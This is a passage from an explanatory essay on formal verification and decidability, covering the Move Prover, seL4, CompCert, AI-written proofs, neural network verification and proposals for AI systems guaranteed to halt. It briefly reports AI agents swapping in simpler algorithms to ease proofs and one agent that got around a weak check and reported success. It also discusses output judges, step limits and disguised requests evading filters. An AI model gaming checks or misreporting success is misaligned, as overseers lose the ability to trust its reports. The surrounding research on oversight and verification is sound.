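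*Fast and Reliable Formal Verification of Smart Contracts with the Move Prover* (Dill, Grieskamp and colleagues, 2021) reports that the prover could check all the Move code for Diem in a few minutes. The project accepted no change to its core code until the prover had verified it. Dill and colleagues attribute the prover's speed partly to Move itself, which prevents two parts of a program from changing the same data under different names.

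Meta's project ended in 2022 without launching the currency, but the blockchains Aptos and Sui adopted versions of Move and still use them. Developers can publish contracts on these blockchains without proving anything about them, whereas eBPF programs must pass the Linux kernel's checks. The prover was still under development in 2026. *Formal Verification of Imperative First-Class Functions in Move* (2026) deals with functions that a program can store and pass like data, which are harder to verify because the code containing a call may not determine which function will run.

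## Proofs about one program: seL4, CompCert and machine-written proofs

The Move Prover doesn't have to show that a loop ends, because gas will stop it anyway. Operating-system kernels and compilers have no gas, and programmers often write them in C, which has unrestricted loops. A full proof for such a program has to show that it eventually returns a result and that the result is correct. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof for a single program.

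### One loop, proved correct

The following program divides a whole number a by a whole number b through repeated subtraction:

```
q = 0
r = a
while r >= b:
    r = r - b
    q = q + 1
```

Its specification is that for every a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 1, the program halts with a = q·b + r and 0 ≤ r < b, so q is the quotient and r the remainder. If a is 17 and b is 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2, and q ends at 3.

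A suitable invariant is "a = q·b + r, and r is not negative". It holds before the loop, when q is 0 and r is a. Each pass subtracts b from r and adds 1 to q, so q·b + r stays the same. A pass happens only if r is at least b, so r can't become negative. When the loop ends, r is less than b, and this together with the invariant is what the specification requires.

Proving that the loop ends requires a termination measure, a whole number that falls with every pass but can't fall below zero. Here r works, because it falls by at least one each time, so there can be at most a passes. If b were 0, r would never fall and the program would run forever, even though the invariant would hold on every pass. The specification therefore requires b ≥ 1.

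Once someone supplies the invariant and the measure, the rest is routine algebra, which a tool can often do automatically. Finding them is harder. A loop that halts on every permitted input always has a measure, the number of passes it has left. An algorithm that could tell whether any given loop has a measure would therefore solve the halting problem.

### Checking a proof and finding one

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check every step and will always finish, so it is decidable whether a given text proves a given statement. But the question of whether a statement has any proof is undecidable in general. A program can search through all possible texts in order of length, but if there is no proof, the search never ends.

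Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, used this difference to let a computer run code from strangers. The code consumer, who runs the program, publishes a safety policy, such as allowing programs to read only certain parts of memory. The code producer, who writes the program, must send a proof that the program obeys the policy. The producer can take any amount of time to find the proof, and the consumer only has to check it.

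The consumer must also check that the proof is about the program that arrived. A tool on the consumer's side therefore reads through the machine code once and builds a formula, the verification condition, that the proof must establish. An instruction that reads memory adds the requirement that the address is readable, and a branch adds requirements for both cases. The producer supplies an invariant for each loop, as users of the Move Prover do, so the tool doesn't have to follow every iteration.

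Necula proved that a program with a valid proof of this formula reads only permitted memory, though it may still run forever. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check normally fails, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee applied the method to operating-system kernels, which can run an extension at full speed after checking its proof.

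Such a kernel is a sound checker, so Reading 4 still applies. But when it rejects a safe program, the programmer can keep the program and look for a better proof, rather than having to rewrite the program as with the ordinary eBPF verifier.

### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system kernel that does little more than divide up memory and processor time and pass messages between programs. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the group verified 7,500. The proof took 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 27 for each verified line of C. The whole project, including design, programming and the development of new tools, took about 25 person-years. About twelve of those went into verifying the kernel itself.

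The main theorem about seL4, proved in 2009, is functional correctness, which means that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing else. For some versions of the kernel, the seL4 project has since proved that the machine code matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. It has also proved, for some versions, that a program can't modify another program's data (integrity), learn its secrets (confidentiality) or interfere with its access to resources (availability) without authorisation.

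The programs running on the kernel can be anything, including a Python interpreter or malware, and nobody has to predict what they will do. The hardware blocks direct access to other programs' memory, so a program can reach it only through requests to the kernel. The kernel is in effect an endless loop that handles one request per pass. If handling any possible request preserves the separation between programs, the separation holds after any number of requests. This is the same form of argument as for the division loop, except that here an arbitrary program determines what happens on each pass.

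A machine that runs seL4 with arbitrary software can compute anything its memory allows, and it has a proved safety property. This is strong evidence against Reading 2, because seL4 is a working system that people use, unlike the universal program with the cut wire. But the guarantee similarly requires that whoever sets up the system not give isolated programs write access to each other. The proof also doesn't show that programs running on the kernel compute the right answers.

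seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining places where something could go wrong. The project takes it on trust that about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code are correct, and that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor and could overwrite the kernel, so their drivers need separate verification. The confidentiality theorem doesn't cover timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

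The seL4 project reports that since 2009 nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code, which is now about 10,000 lines. In the same period, developers found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the multicore version, and small defects in every kind of code that the proof assumes is correct. These findings are self-reported, but the developers' general care is unlikely to explain the difference, because the verified and unverified code come from the same project.

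### CompCert and a search for compiler errors

The C compiler CompCert has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves program behaviour, even though no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave the same. The proof shows that each stage of the translation preserves whatever the source program does, so it doesn't depend on working out what a particular program does. CompCert's developers wrote most of the compiler in Coq, a total language, which means that every program written in it terminates, but the C programs that CompCert compiles can run forever.

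In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues independently tested compilers with Csmith, their tool for generating random valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler had to be wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

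CompCert also produced wrong code at first, but the errors were in parts of its front end that the proof did not yet cover. After about six CPU-years of testing, Yang and colleagues could not find any wrong-code errors in the version under development in early 2011. They found bugs in the middle end, the stages that optimise a program, in all the other compilers, but none in CompCert, where these stages had proofs. Random testing can't show that a compiler has no errors, but the errors people found in CompCert, as in seL4, were outside what had been proved.

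### Programs that search for termination proofs

People had to find the invariants and measures for both proofs themselves. Termination provers search for them automatically and report that a program halts, that it can run forever, or that the search was inconclusive. *AProVE (KoAT + LoAT)*, by Lommen and Giesl, describes one for C. This prover first turns the program into a simpler system of rules that change whole numbers. One component then tries to prove that this system must stop, and another looks for a run that never ends.

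*termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026) reports on the annual competition for such tools. In July 2026, 13 maintained tools and four older ones competed in 13 categories. Lommen and Giesl's tool won the category for C programs by 12 points, but the whole category produced only one new proof. Earlier that year, the same tool came third, behind PROTON and UAutomizer, for termination of C programs at SV-COMP (2026), a broader competition for program verifiers.

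Progress was faster for string rewriting systems, which repeatedly replace one piece of text with another and can simulate any Turing machine. The tool MnM found 131 new proofs for a set of problems from the previous year. The tools produced no answer for 11 of 16 other new rewriting problems, most of which were designed to run forever without repeating themselves. AProVE gave a faulty proof that one of the 16 halts. In another category, two tools gave contradictory answers, and Frohn reports that the conflict could not be resolved.

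### Proofs written by AI

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says that verified software is still rare mainly because writing proofs by hand takes so much effort. It notes that CompCert has been in development for about 20 years. Language models can write the proofs instead, and as with BCF's external solver, nobody has to trust them.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. Of the benchmark's 12,504 specifications, the tests used the 10,868 that passed quality checks. The share of tasks solved by at least one model was 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus use solvers that fill in much of the proof automatically. On an older set of Dafny tasks where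 the program was already given, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

Results for Lean soon improved too. In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight model the program and specification for each of the 189 tasks in *VERINA* (2025). The model proved 188 of them and showed that the remaining statement was false because its specification left out a necessary condition, like b ≥ 1 in the division program. On another benchmark, the model wrote all 77 programs and proved them correct. The average cost on both benchmarks was less than ten cents per task, including failed attempts.

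*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated 1,007 Rust programs for competitive-programming problems, along with their specifications, into Lean. This produced 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20. Earlier in 2026, the best model had completed 14 percent of the benchmark's proofs, but it had to write them for Verus and had only one attempt at each.

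One of the programs reverses the digits of a number by repeatedly removing its last digit and attaching that digit to the end of the result. Claude's invariant was that neither the remaining number nor the result is negative, and that continuing from their current values leads to the expected answer. Claude wrote the whole proof, about 150 lines, in roughly two minutes. The benchmark's own proof, which Claude had no access to, uses essentially the same invariant.

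These programs are short, and larger ones are harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications. The best agent proved 87 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects within the 90-minute limit. Many of the unproved specifications depended on the same few invariants, which the agent did not find.

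Agents sometimes made the proofs easier by changing the program. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler but less efficient one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. They traded speed for provability without changing the language.

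The largest effort so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 900 times that of the original seL4 proof. The two are not directly comparable, because the seL4 proof covers everything the verified code does, while Claude's proofs cover selected properties.

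### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker can't determine whether a specification describes what people wanted. If the specification of the division program left out the condition r < b, a program that always returned q = 0 and r = a would satisfy it. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations of the originals.

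*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem on 500 reported faults in real Python projects. In one of them, a charting library cut off part of a plot because it had miscalculated the plot's boundaries. The formal specification requires every point to lie within the boundaries and each boundary to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program could return boundaries that are far too wide and still have a valid proof.

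With a correct formal specification, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 95 percent of the faults, compared with 85 percent without one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than with no specification. Only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit, and the usual failure was to specify only part of the required behaviour. Ordinary tests are an inadequate substitute for a specification, because Ma and colleagues found counterexamples to about a quarter of the fixes that had passed every test.

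Proof attempts can reveal some faulty specifications. Ganguly and colleagues report that their system refuted nine of the 600 statements in one benchmark, and the agents in *Vero* could submit proofs that no program could meet a given specification. But this works only for specifications that require too much. Leaving out a requirement makes the proof easier, and a successful proof doesn't reveal the omission.

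Tests with wrong answers can help here. Serbanuta and colleagues tested 658 of their specifications on known correct answers, which a specification must accept, and on altered answers, which it must reject. The tests could not validate the other 349, so an AI agent reviewed some of them.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes errors that remained after proof in security software written by AI agents. One encoder worked for only one set of parameters, and a mix-up in deriving a cryptographic key passed every check. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

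Proof checkers can have errors too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, and recommends several tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code. Ganguly et al. and Serbanuta et al. both made sure that the AI had not changed the theorem or added its own axioms.

### What cheaper proofs change

Making proofs easier to write doesn't affect the theorems behind the trade-off. Kang and Kim's result about statistical models that propose proofs applies to these AI systems too, however good they become.

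However, cheaper proofs weaken the case for restricted languages. Turner's rule for recursion and the eBPF verifier's simple range checks both save the labour of finding a proof. If an AI system can supply one for about a dollar, a designer can allow unrestricted loops, require a proof with each program, as Necula proposed, and reject far fewer good programs. For short programs with a clear specification, most of the trade-off came from the cost of proofs, which has fallen sharply. The unfinished projects in *Vero* suggest that this cost is still substantial for larger software.

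*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a verification company, argues that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and to the models of the software that proofs rely on. Restricting the language does little to solve this. A total language would guarantee that the charting library's calculation halts, but somebody would still have to specify that the boundaries must touch the outermost points.

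## Neural networks and AI agents with a step limit

A programmer can write a loop with an invariant in mind and use that invariant to prove properties of the loop. A neural network, by contrast, consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Usually nobody can explain what a particular parameter contributes, so nobody can supply a proof from their understanding of the design, as the loop's programmer can.

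In a feed-forward network, each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function to them, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One pass takes a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons, so it always halts. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, reads a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. A pass over a longer sequence takes more computation but still halts.

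A language model writes an answer in a loop, adding each new token to the text and then reading the longer text to produce the next one, until it produces a token that marks the end. An AI agent runs this loop inside another, in which the model calls tools and reads their results. Neither loop is certain to end by itself.

### Which networks are Turing-complete

Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1992 that recurrent networks, which feed their own values back in at every step, can simulate any Turing machine if those values have unlimited precision. The network can then store the machine's tape in the digits of a number, much as matklad's LOOP program does. If 0.212 represents three squares of tape, dividing by ten and adding 0.1 puts a new symbol in front, giving 0.1212. A tape with a million symbols needs a number with about a million digits, but real networks usually keep 32 bits or fewer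 per number.

Brosamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, call a 2021 proof by Pérez and colleagues the fundamental work on transformers. The proof allows the transformer unlimited intermediate tokens and requires its precision to grow with the length of the input. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, object that many such results build a different transformer for each input length, while people use one model for all inputs.

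Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep the number of parameters and the precision fixed and enlarge only the context window, the stretch of recent text that the model can read. The window holds the tape of the Turing machine that the transformer simulates. At each step the transformer reads the oldest token, writes an updated copy at the end, and drops the old one, so the tape cycles through the window. Li and Wang prove that a window of length s gives the transformer the same power as a Turing machine with about s squares of tape, so a transformer with a fixed window has finite memory.

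*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer of fixed precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length. Rounding makes position codes repeat, and the weight of any one token among very many can round to zero. This does not contradict Li and Wang, because their construction adjusts the position codes whenever the window grows, while Qiao and colleagues keep the whole transformer fixed.

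An agent can make up for this limit. In Qiao and colleagues' design, one transformer decides whether to continue, another carries out a single step of a Turing machine, and simple tools read and write an external memory. For every Turing machine, some agent of this kind reproduces its results, and if the machine takes n steps, the agent needs at most n + 1 rounds. Schuurmans had already shown in 2023 that a language model with external memory is computationally universal. In both cases, the computational power comes from the loop and the memory, because each call to the model does only a small, bounded amount of work.

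Unlike the transformers in these proofs, trained transformers make mistakes. Qiao and colleagues also gave three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. On expressions with 30 operators, the models were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate when they worked step by step as agents than when they answered in one go, but the agent based on GLM4.5-air still got almost 17 percent of all the expressions wrong.

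Once a language model can simulate Turing machines, the usual impossibility results apply to it. *The hard problem of hard alignment* describes a model that resembles Alfonseca and colleagues' HaltHarm. It writes one harmless sentence about each step of a Turing machine and advocates violence if the machine halts. This is another example of Reading 1, and it depends on unlimited output. If output is limited to 10,000 tokens, one can run the model on the given prompt and check whether it advocates violence.

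### Questions about every possible input

However, people usually want a guarantee for all prompts, which is difficult even for a single pass. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that read a text once and accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. They asked whether an algorithm can determine, for any such transformer, whether it accepts at least one text. For example, a user might want to know whether any message containing certain suspicious words gets past the filter.

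With unlimited precision, it is undecidable whether a transformer accepts at least one input. The proof uses tiling puzzles, in which rules specify which tiles in the rows may be neighbours, and the first and last tiles are fixed. No algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether a finite arrangement exists. Sälzer and colleagues turn each puzzle into a transformer that reads a list of tiles, works out each tile's row and column, and accepts the list if all the neighbours follow the rules. The transformer always halts and checks any proposed solution correctly, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a solution exists. Formal proofs have the same asymmetry between checking and finding.

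Whether a transformer accepts at least one text stays undecidable if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. It becomes decidable if the texts have a maximum length, since there are then finitely many to try, or if every number has a fixed number of bits, even when the texts can be of any length. A transformer with fixed precision can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so a very long accepted text must contain passages whose removal would not change the verdict. If the transformer accepts anything, it therefore accepts some text whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size.

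This makes the search finite, but it can still be impractically long in the worst case. For one class of fixed-precision transformers, Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. Their undecidability and hardness proofs assume that the transformer gives all its attention to the highest-scoring tokens. Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the results also hold for softmax, the function real models use to spread attention over all tokens.

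### What verifying a network costs

For feed-forward networks with fixed-size inputs, the only difficulty is the amount of computation required. Suppose a network takes one input x between −1 and 1 and computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The output is the distance of x from zero, so it never exceeds 1. A tool that tracks the range of each term separately can bound each term by 1, but can only bound the sum by 2. The eBPF verifier loses information in the same way with its two stack traces. Splitting the problem at x = 0 gives the correct bound. The second term is zero when x is at least 0, and the first is zero when x is at most 0, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases.

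Each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative may require such a split, and 300 of them give up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoided most of these splits. They tested it mainly on 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Checking one property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some checks did not finish. By 2026 an annual competition allowed 116 seconds for each of these problems.

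*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 percent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Like most of the best tools, it calculates bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor and splits a case when the bounds are too loose. A deliberately simple tool that calculated similar bounds without splitting settled 1,551 problems.

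The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but parameter count alone is a poor measure of how hard verification is. Some of this network's specifications let only a single pixel change. The two vision transformers in another benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and their designers had reduced the layers and simplified the architecture to make verification possible. Most of the image specifications are local, meaning they require that small changes to one particular picture leave its classification unchanged, and they guarantee nothing about other pictures. One benchmark requires a guarantee for every state of a control system, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs.

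Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include image classifiers trained this way. On the standard image set CIFAR-10, one of them classified 83.5 percent of the pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 percent were classified correctly and would remain so under very small changes to the picture. A wider version classified 85.4 percent correctly, but the proved share fell to 60.3 percent, and 14.3 percent of the checks ran out of time. When the networks had to withstand changes four times as large, accuracy fell to about 57 percent.

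The verification tools can also be wrong. The winner gave one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the fourth-place tool gave 94. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, gave none and settled 3,108 problems, although its developers had Claude write it in two months. Even a correct algorithm may prove a property that assumes exact arithmetic, when the real network rounds its numbers. Near the boundary of a specification, the same input can count as a violation on one computer and not on another. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that an independent program can check, as BCF does for eBPF.

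### Building an AI that has to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose to avoid Rice's theorem by restricting the AI's design. Their article is the journal version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that somebody has already written a judge, a program J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. They also assume that every input has at least one acceptable output. They then offer several ways to ensure that the AI always satisfies J.

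One approach is to start with a finite set of models and operations that have the required property, and to build only systems that inherit the property from those parts. There are infinitely many such systems, and a program can list them. Halting is the clearest example, because any finite stack of network layers halts if each layer does. But many other properties are not preserved when parts are combined. Suppose the judge allows an output to exceed the input by at most 10. Two programs that each add 8 obey this rule, but running one after the other adds 16, which breaks it. Melo and colleagues don't identify a set of operations that would preserve a property as complicated as giving good advice, and they leave it to future work to apply the approach to language models.

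A second way is exhaustive checking. If a network always halts and its input has L bits, one can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and pass each result to the judge. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 24,576 bits, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive checking is intractable and suggest examining the regions in which the network behaves as a linear function instead of the individual inputs. The splitting in α,β-CROWN uses the same structure, but the number of regions can also be enormous.

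Their third proposal is to check each output instead of the network. The system runs the network, passes the output to the judge, and replaces a rejected output with one that the judge is known to accept. The combined system then satisfies J on every input, whatever the network has learned. This requires that the network and the judge both halt, and that the system have an acceptable substitute ready for each input. Too many substitutions would make the system useless. A filter that forces a confidence score to lie between 0 and 1 is an easy case because the rule is simple and any number in that range is an acceptable substitute.

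For a general assistant, almost all the difficulty shifts to the judge, J. Melo and colleagues point out that users can disguise a request by translating it into a form the model accepts and translating the answer back. A judge that sees only the disguised text may approve it. They compare their filter with Constitutional Classifiers, which block harmful outputs from language models but learned what to block from examples and come without a proof.

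### Ending the agent's loop

A judge that examines one output at a time doesn't guarantee that an agent's loop will end. Melo and colleagues therefore add a counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps. Alternatively, the model could contain a hidden variable, θ, that eventually forces it into a final state it can't leave. A small group of final states would also work, even if the system keeps cycling among them. Melo and colleagues suggest about 32 (2⁵) final states, so that human specialists could examine every one.

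An agent's step limit works like Ethereum's gas, but stopping an agent can have worse consequences. When a transaction runs out of gas, Ethereum's nodes undo its changes, but if an agent reaches its limit partway through a batch of emails, the ones it has sent can't be undone. The limit must also cover the agent's tools, because a program the agent started may keep running after the agent itself has halted.

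In the journal version, Melo and colleagues also propose giving the agent an incentive to stop. Its utility is U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that rises with time and eventually exceeds every possible reward. They write that this mathematically guarantees halting, but it does so only if the agent maximises U and gains by stopping. They also warn that a trained model may pursue an objective other than the one its designers specified. The time penalty could fail for that reason, whereas an external counter stops the agent whatever objective it pursues.

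### Does halting make everything else decidable?

Melo and colleagues claim that once an autonomous system's halting is decidable, its other non-trivial properties, including alignment, are decidable too. They add that decidability doesn't make the system aligned, and that checking may still be intractable. But the claim holds only under a condition that they mention for neural networks and then omit.

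If an agent has a step limit and its inputs are limited in size, one can check whether a judge would accept all its outputs, provided the judge also halts. Suppose the agent runs for at most T rounds and receives at most L bits in each, including any random numbers it uses. There are then at most about 2^(T·L) different histories, so one can run the agent on all of them and apply the judge to every output.

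When inputs are unlimited, a guarantee of halting does not make every property decidable. Total programs halt on every input, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary one always returns 0. The spam-filter transformers of Sälzer and colleagues halt after a single pass, but with unlimited precision, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary one accepts at least one input.

A step limit alone may not make a transformer's properties decidable. A Turing machine that stops after T steps has read at most T squares of its tape, so only finitely many inputs need to be checked. A transformer reads the entire text in one pass, whatever its length, so a limit on the number of passes still leaves infinitely many inputs to check unless the context window or the numerical precision is also limited. Real systems limit both, so their properties are decidable in principle, but the step limit is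 only part of the reason.

### What finite memory changes

One could object that this trade-off is irrelevant to real computers because their memory is finite. Without further input, such a machine must eventually halt or return to an earlier state, so its behaviour is decidable in principle.

A language model with 100,000 possible tokens and a window of a million tokens has 10 to the power of 5,000,000 possible full windows. If the model always picks its most likely token, then once a window recurs, so does everything after it. Running the model until a window recurs would therefore settle whether it ever writes a particular sentence, but this could take unimaginably long.

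Melo and colleagues reply to the objection that checking one computer requires a much larger one, which requires a larger one still. The objection exaggerates the memory required. One can simulate two copies of the machine, the second at twice the speed of the first. If the fast copy halts, the machine halts, and if the two copies are ever in the same state after the start, the machine is in a loop. This takes only a little more than twice the memory of the original machine, although the time grows exponentially. The objection is still partly right. A machine doesn't have enough memory to run this check on itself, so the usual contradiction doesn't arise, and no machine can check every machine of its own size this way.

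Their more practical reply is that the number of states should be about 2⁸⁰ instead of the 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of a machine with a megabit of memory. Even at a billion states per second, one processor would need about 38 million years to go through 2⁸⁰ states, and a million processors would need 38 years. An 80-bit memory also holds only ten letters of ordinary text.

Exhaustive search is only one way to prove a property, however. Finite memory makes it possible in theory to check every state, but the computers that run seL4 have far too many states to do this in practice. The proof about the seL4 kernel doesn't require checking them one by one.

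### Gumbau's argument about all finite machines

Gumbau Mezquita argues that considering only finite machines that halt doesn't save Melo and colleagues' position, because of a theorem Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem states that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order sentences describe objects and the relations between them, and a finite structure is a finite collection of objects with such relations.

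The proof describes the runs of a Turing machine M. The objects serve as moments in time and squares of the tape. The relations specify M's state, the position of its head and the symbol in each square at each moment. One sentence states that M starts correctly, follows its rules and reaches its halting state. If M halts, its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If M runs forever, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would eventually list this negation for each machine that runs forever. Running M alongside the algorithm would then solve the halting problem, because either M would halt or the negation would appear in the list.

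Gumbau Mezquita concludes that certifying a property is decidable for one fixed finite structure but not for all possible finite hardware configurations. He argues that the guarantee for an AI must cover all configurations because the AI may change its own by modifying itself. He adds that the check can be intractable even for one structure, so no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all problems.

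The theorem is correct, but it doesn't refute the case for finite machines. An engineer who wants to certify a particular computer knows how much memory it has. Even if the AI might later move to other computers, there are only finitely many configurations to consider if their memory is capped. The problem becomes undecidable when memory has no upper limit, and Melo and colleagues propose to rule out that case.

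Even without an upper limit, a single proof can cover every size. For example, a Turing machine whose only rule is to stay in its starting state and move right never halts. It begins in that state, and if it is there at one moment, it is there at the next, so by induction it never leaves. This proof holds for a structure with ten moments or ten billion. The invariant for the division program likewise works for numbers of any length. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm finds all truths of this kind, but the theorem does not prevent people from proving the ones they need. Like Rice's theorem, it supports Reading 1 but not Reading 2.

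The point about intractability is sounder, though it also concerns the worst case. In the formal statement, Gumbau Mezquita infers that some specifications require exponential time, but assumes only that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory have no polynomial-time solution. Those problems could still have running times between polynomial and exponential. The worst case may also be rare in practice. The competition for neural networks includes problems built from logical puzzles that are hard in general, and α,β-CROWN still settled 94 percent of all the competition's problems.

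Gumbau Mezquita's own example is chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. The game is finite, so the best move in every position is decidable, but no computer could examine them all. Some properties of a chess program can still be proved without doing so. If a program picks its moves from a list of legal ones, proving that it never plays an illegal move only requires verifying the code that makes the list. Proving that it always plays the best move is far harder, and the only known general method is the exhaustive search that Gumbau Mezquita describes.

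## Universal predictors and bounded learners

According to Reading 3, no system that learns without limit has a proof of safety. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described the most extreme such system, a predictor that treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the world.

### Solomonoff's predictor

The predictor receives a sequence one bit at a time and guesses each bit before it arrives. Its hypotheses are all the programs that write bits, and a program of L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. After each new bit, the predictor discards every program whose output doesn't match the sequence. To guess the next bit, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that continue with 0 to the total weight of those that continue with 1.

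Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101. The programs "write 01 forever" and "write 0101010101, then only ones" both match. If the first takes 20 bits and the second takes 30, the first has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight, so its prediction that the next bit is 0 counts for much more than the second's prediction of 1.

*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) lists fast convergence among the advantages of this method. A smaller case shows where the speed comes from. Suppose a predictor starts with 1,024 hypotheses, one of which is true, and always predicts what the majority of the remaining ones predict. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were also wrong and are eliminated. After ten errors, only the true hypothesis is left, so the predictor makes no more errors.

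The same argument works with weights. Solomonoff's weights add up to at most 1, and each error removes at least half of the remaining weight. If a program of 100 bits generates the sequence, its weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is never removed, so the predictor makes at most 100 errors, even though it started with infinitely many hypotheses. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) gives a similar bound for hypotheses that assign probabilities, where the total error is no larger than the number of bits a teacher would need to state the true hypothesis.

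These bounds hold only if the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. If it is missing, the learner can fail badly. Legg and colleagues compare this condition to a Sherlock Holmes story, in which the culprit is always one of the people involved. Solomonoff's predictor avoids the problem for every computable sequence by including every program.

No computer can run the universal predictor. Some programs write a few bits and then run forever without writing another, and no algorithm can always distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. A computer can approximate the weights by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it can't determine how good the approximation is.

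### A sequence for every predictor

For any program p that always halts and predicts the next bit from the bits so far, there is a computable sequence on which p gets every bit wrong. A program q can generate this sequence by running p on the empty sequence and writing the opposite of its prediction, then running p on that one bit and again writing the opposite, and so on. The sequence is computable because p always halts.

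Total languages leave out some total functions for much the same reason. Sterkenburg recounts in a thesis on universal prediction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had used a diagonal argument against an earlier theory of induction. Random guesses don't help the predictor p much, because the program q that writes the sequence can estimate how likely p is to choose each bit and write the less likely one. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable, so no program can compute the opposite of its predictions.

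Every learner that runs on a computer fails on some computable sequences. So if learning without limit means being able to learn every computable sequence, Reading 3 is about machines that nobody can build. It is of practical interest only if it also covers learners that fall short of this ideal but are still very general.

### Learning in the limit

In the 1960s, E. Mark Gold found how general a computable learner can be if it only has to stop making errors eventually, and nobody needs to know when it has made its last one. Suppose a machine can list a class of total programs, which halt on every input. The learner always uses the first program on the list that agrees with everything it has observed, which it can check in finite time because every program halts. Each program listed before the true one either contradicts an observation at some point or keeps making correct predictions, so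 the learner eventually stops making errors.

LOOP programs always halt and can be enumerated, so a computable learner can learn every primitive recursive sequence in the limit. No computable learner can learn all total computable functions in this way. For prediction, this follows from the opposite-bit argument, and Gold proved it for learners that must settle on a program for the function.

With 1,024 hypotheses, a learner that tries them one at a time may go through 1,023 wrong ones and make an error with each, whereas majority voting makes at most ten errors.

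### Predictors that nobody can prove strong

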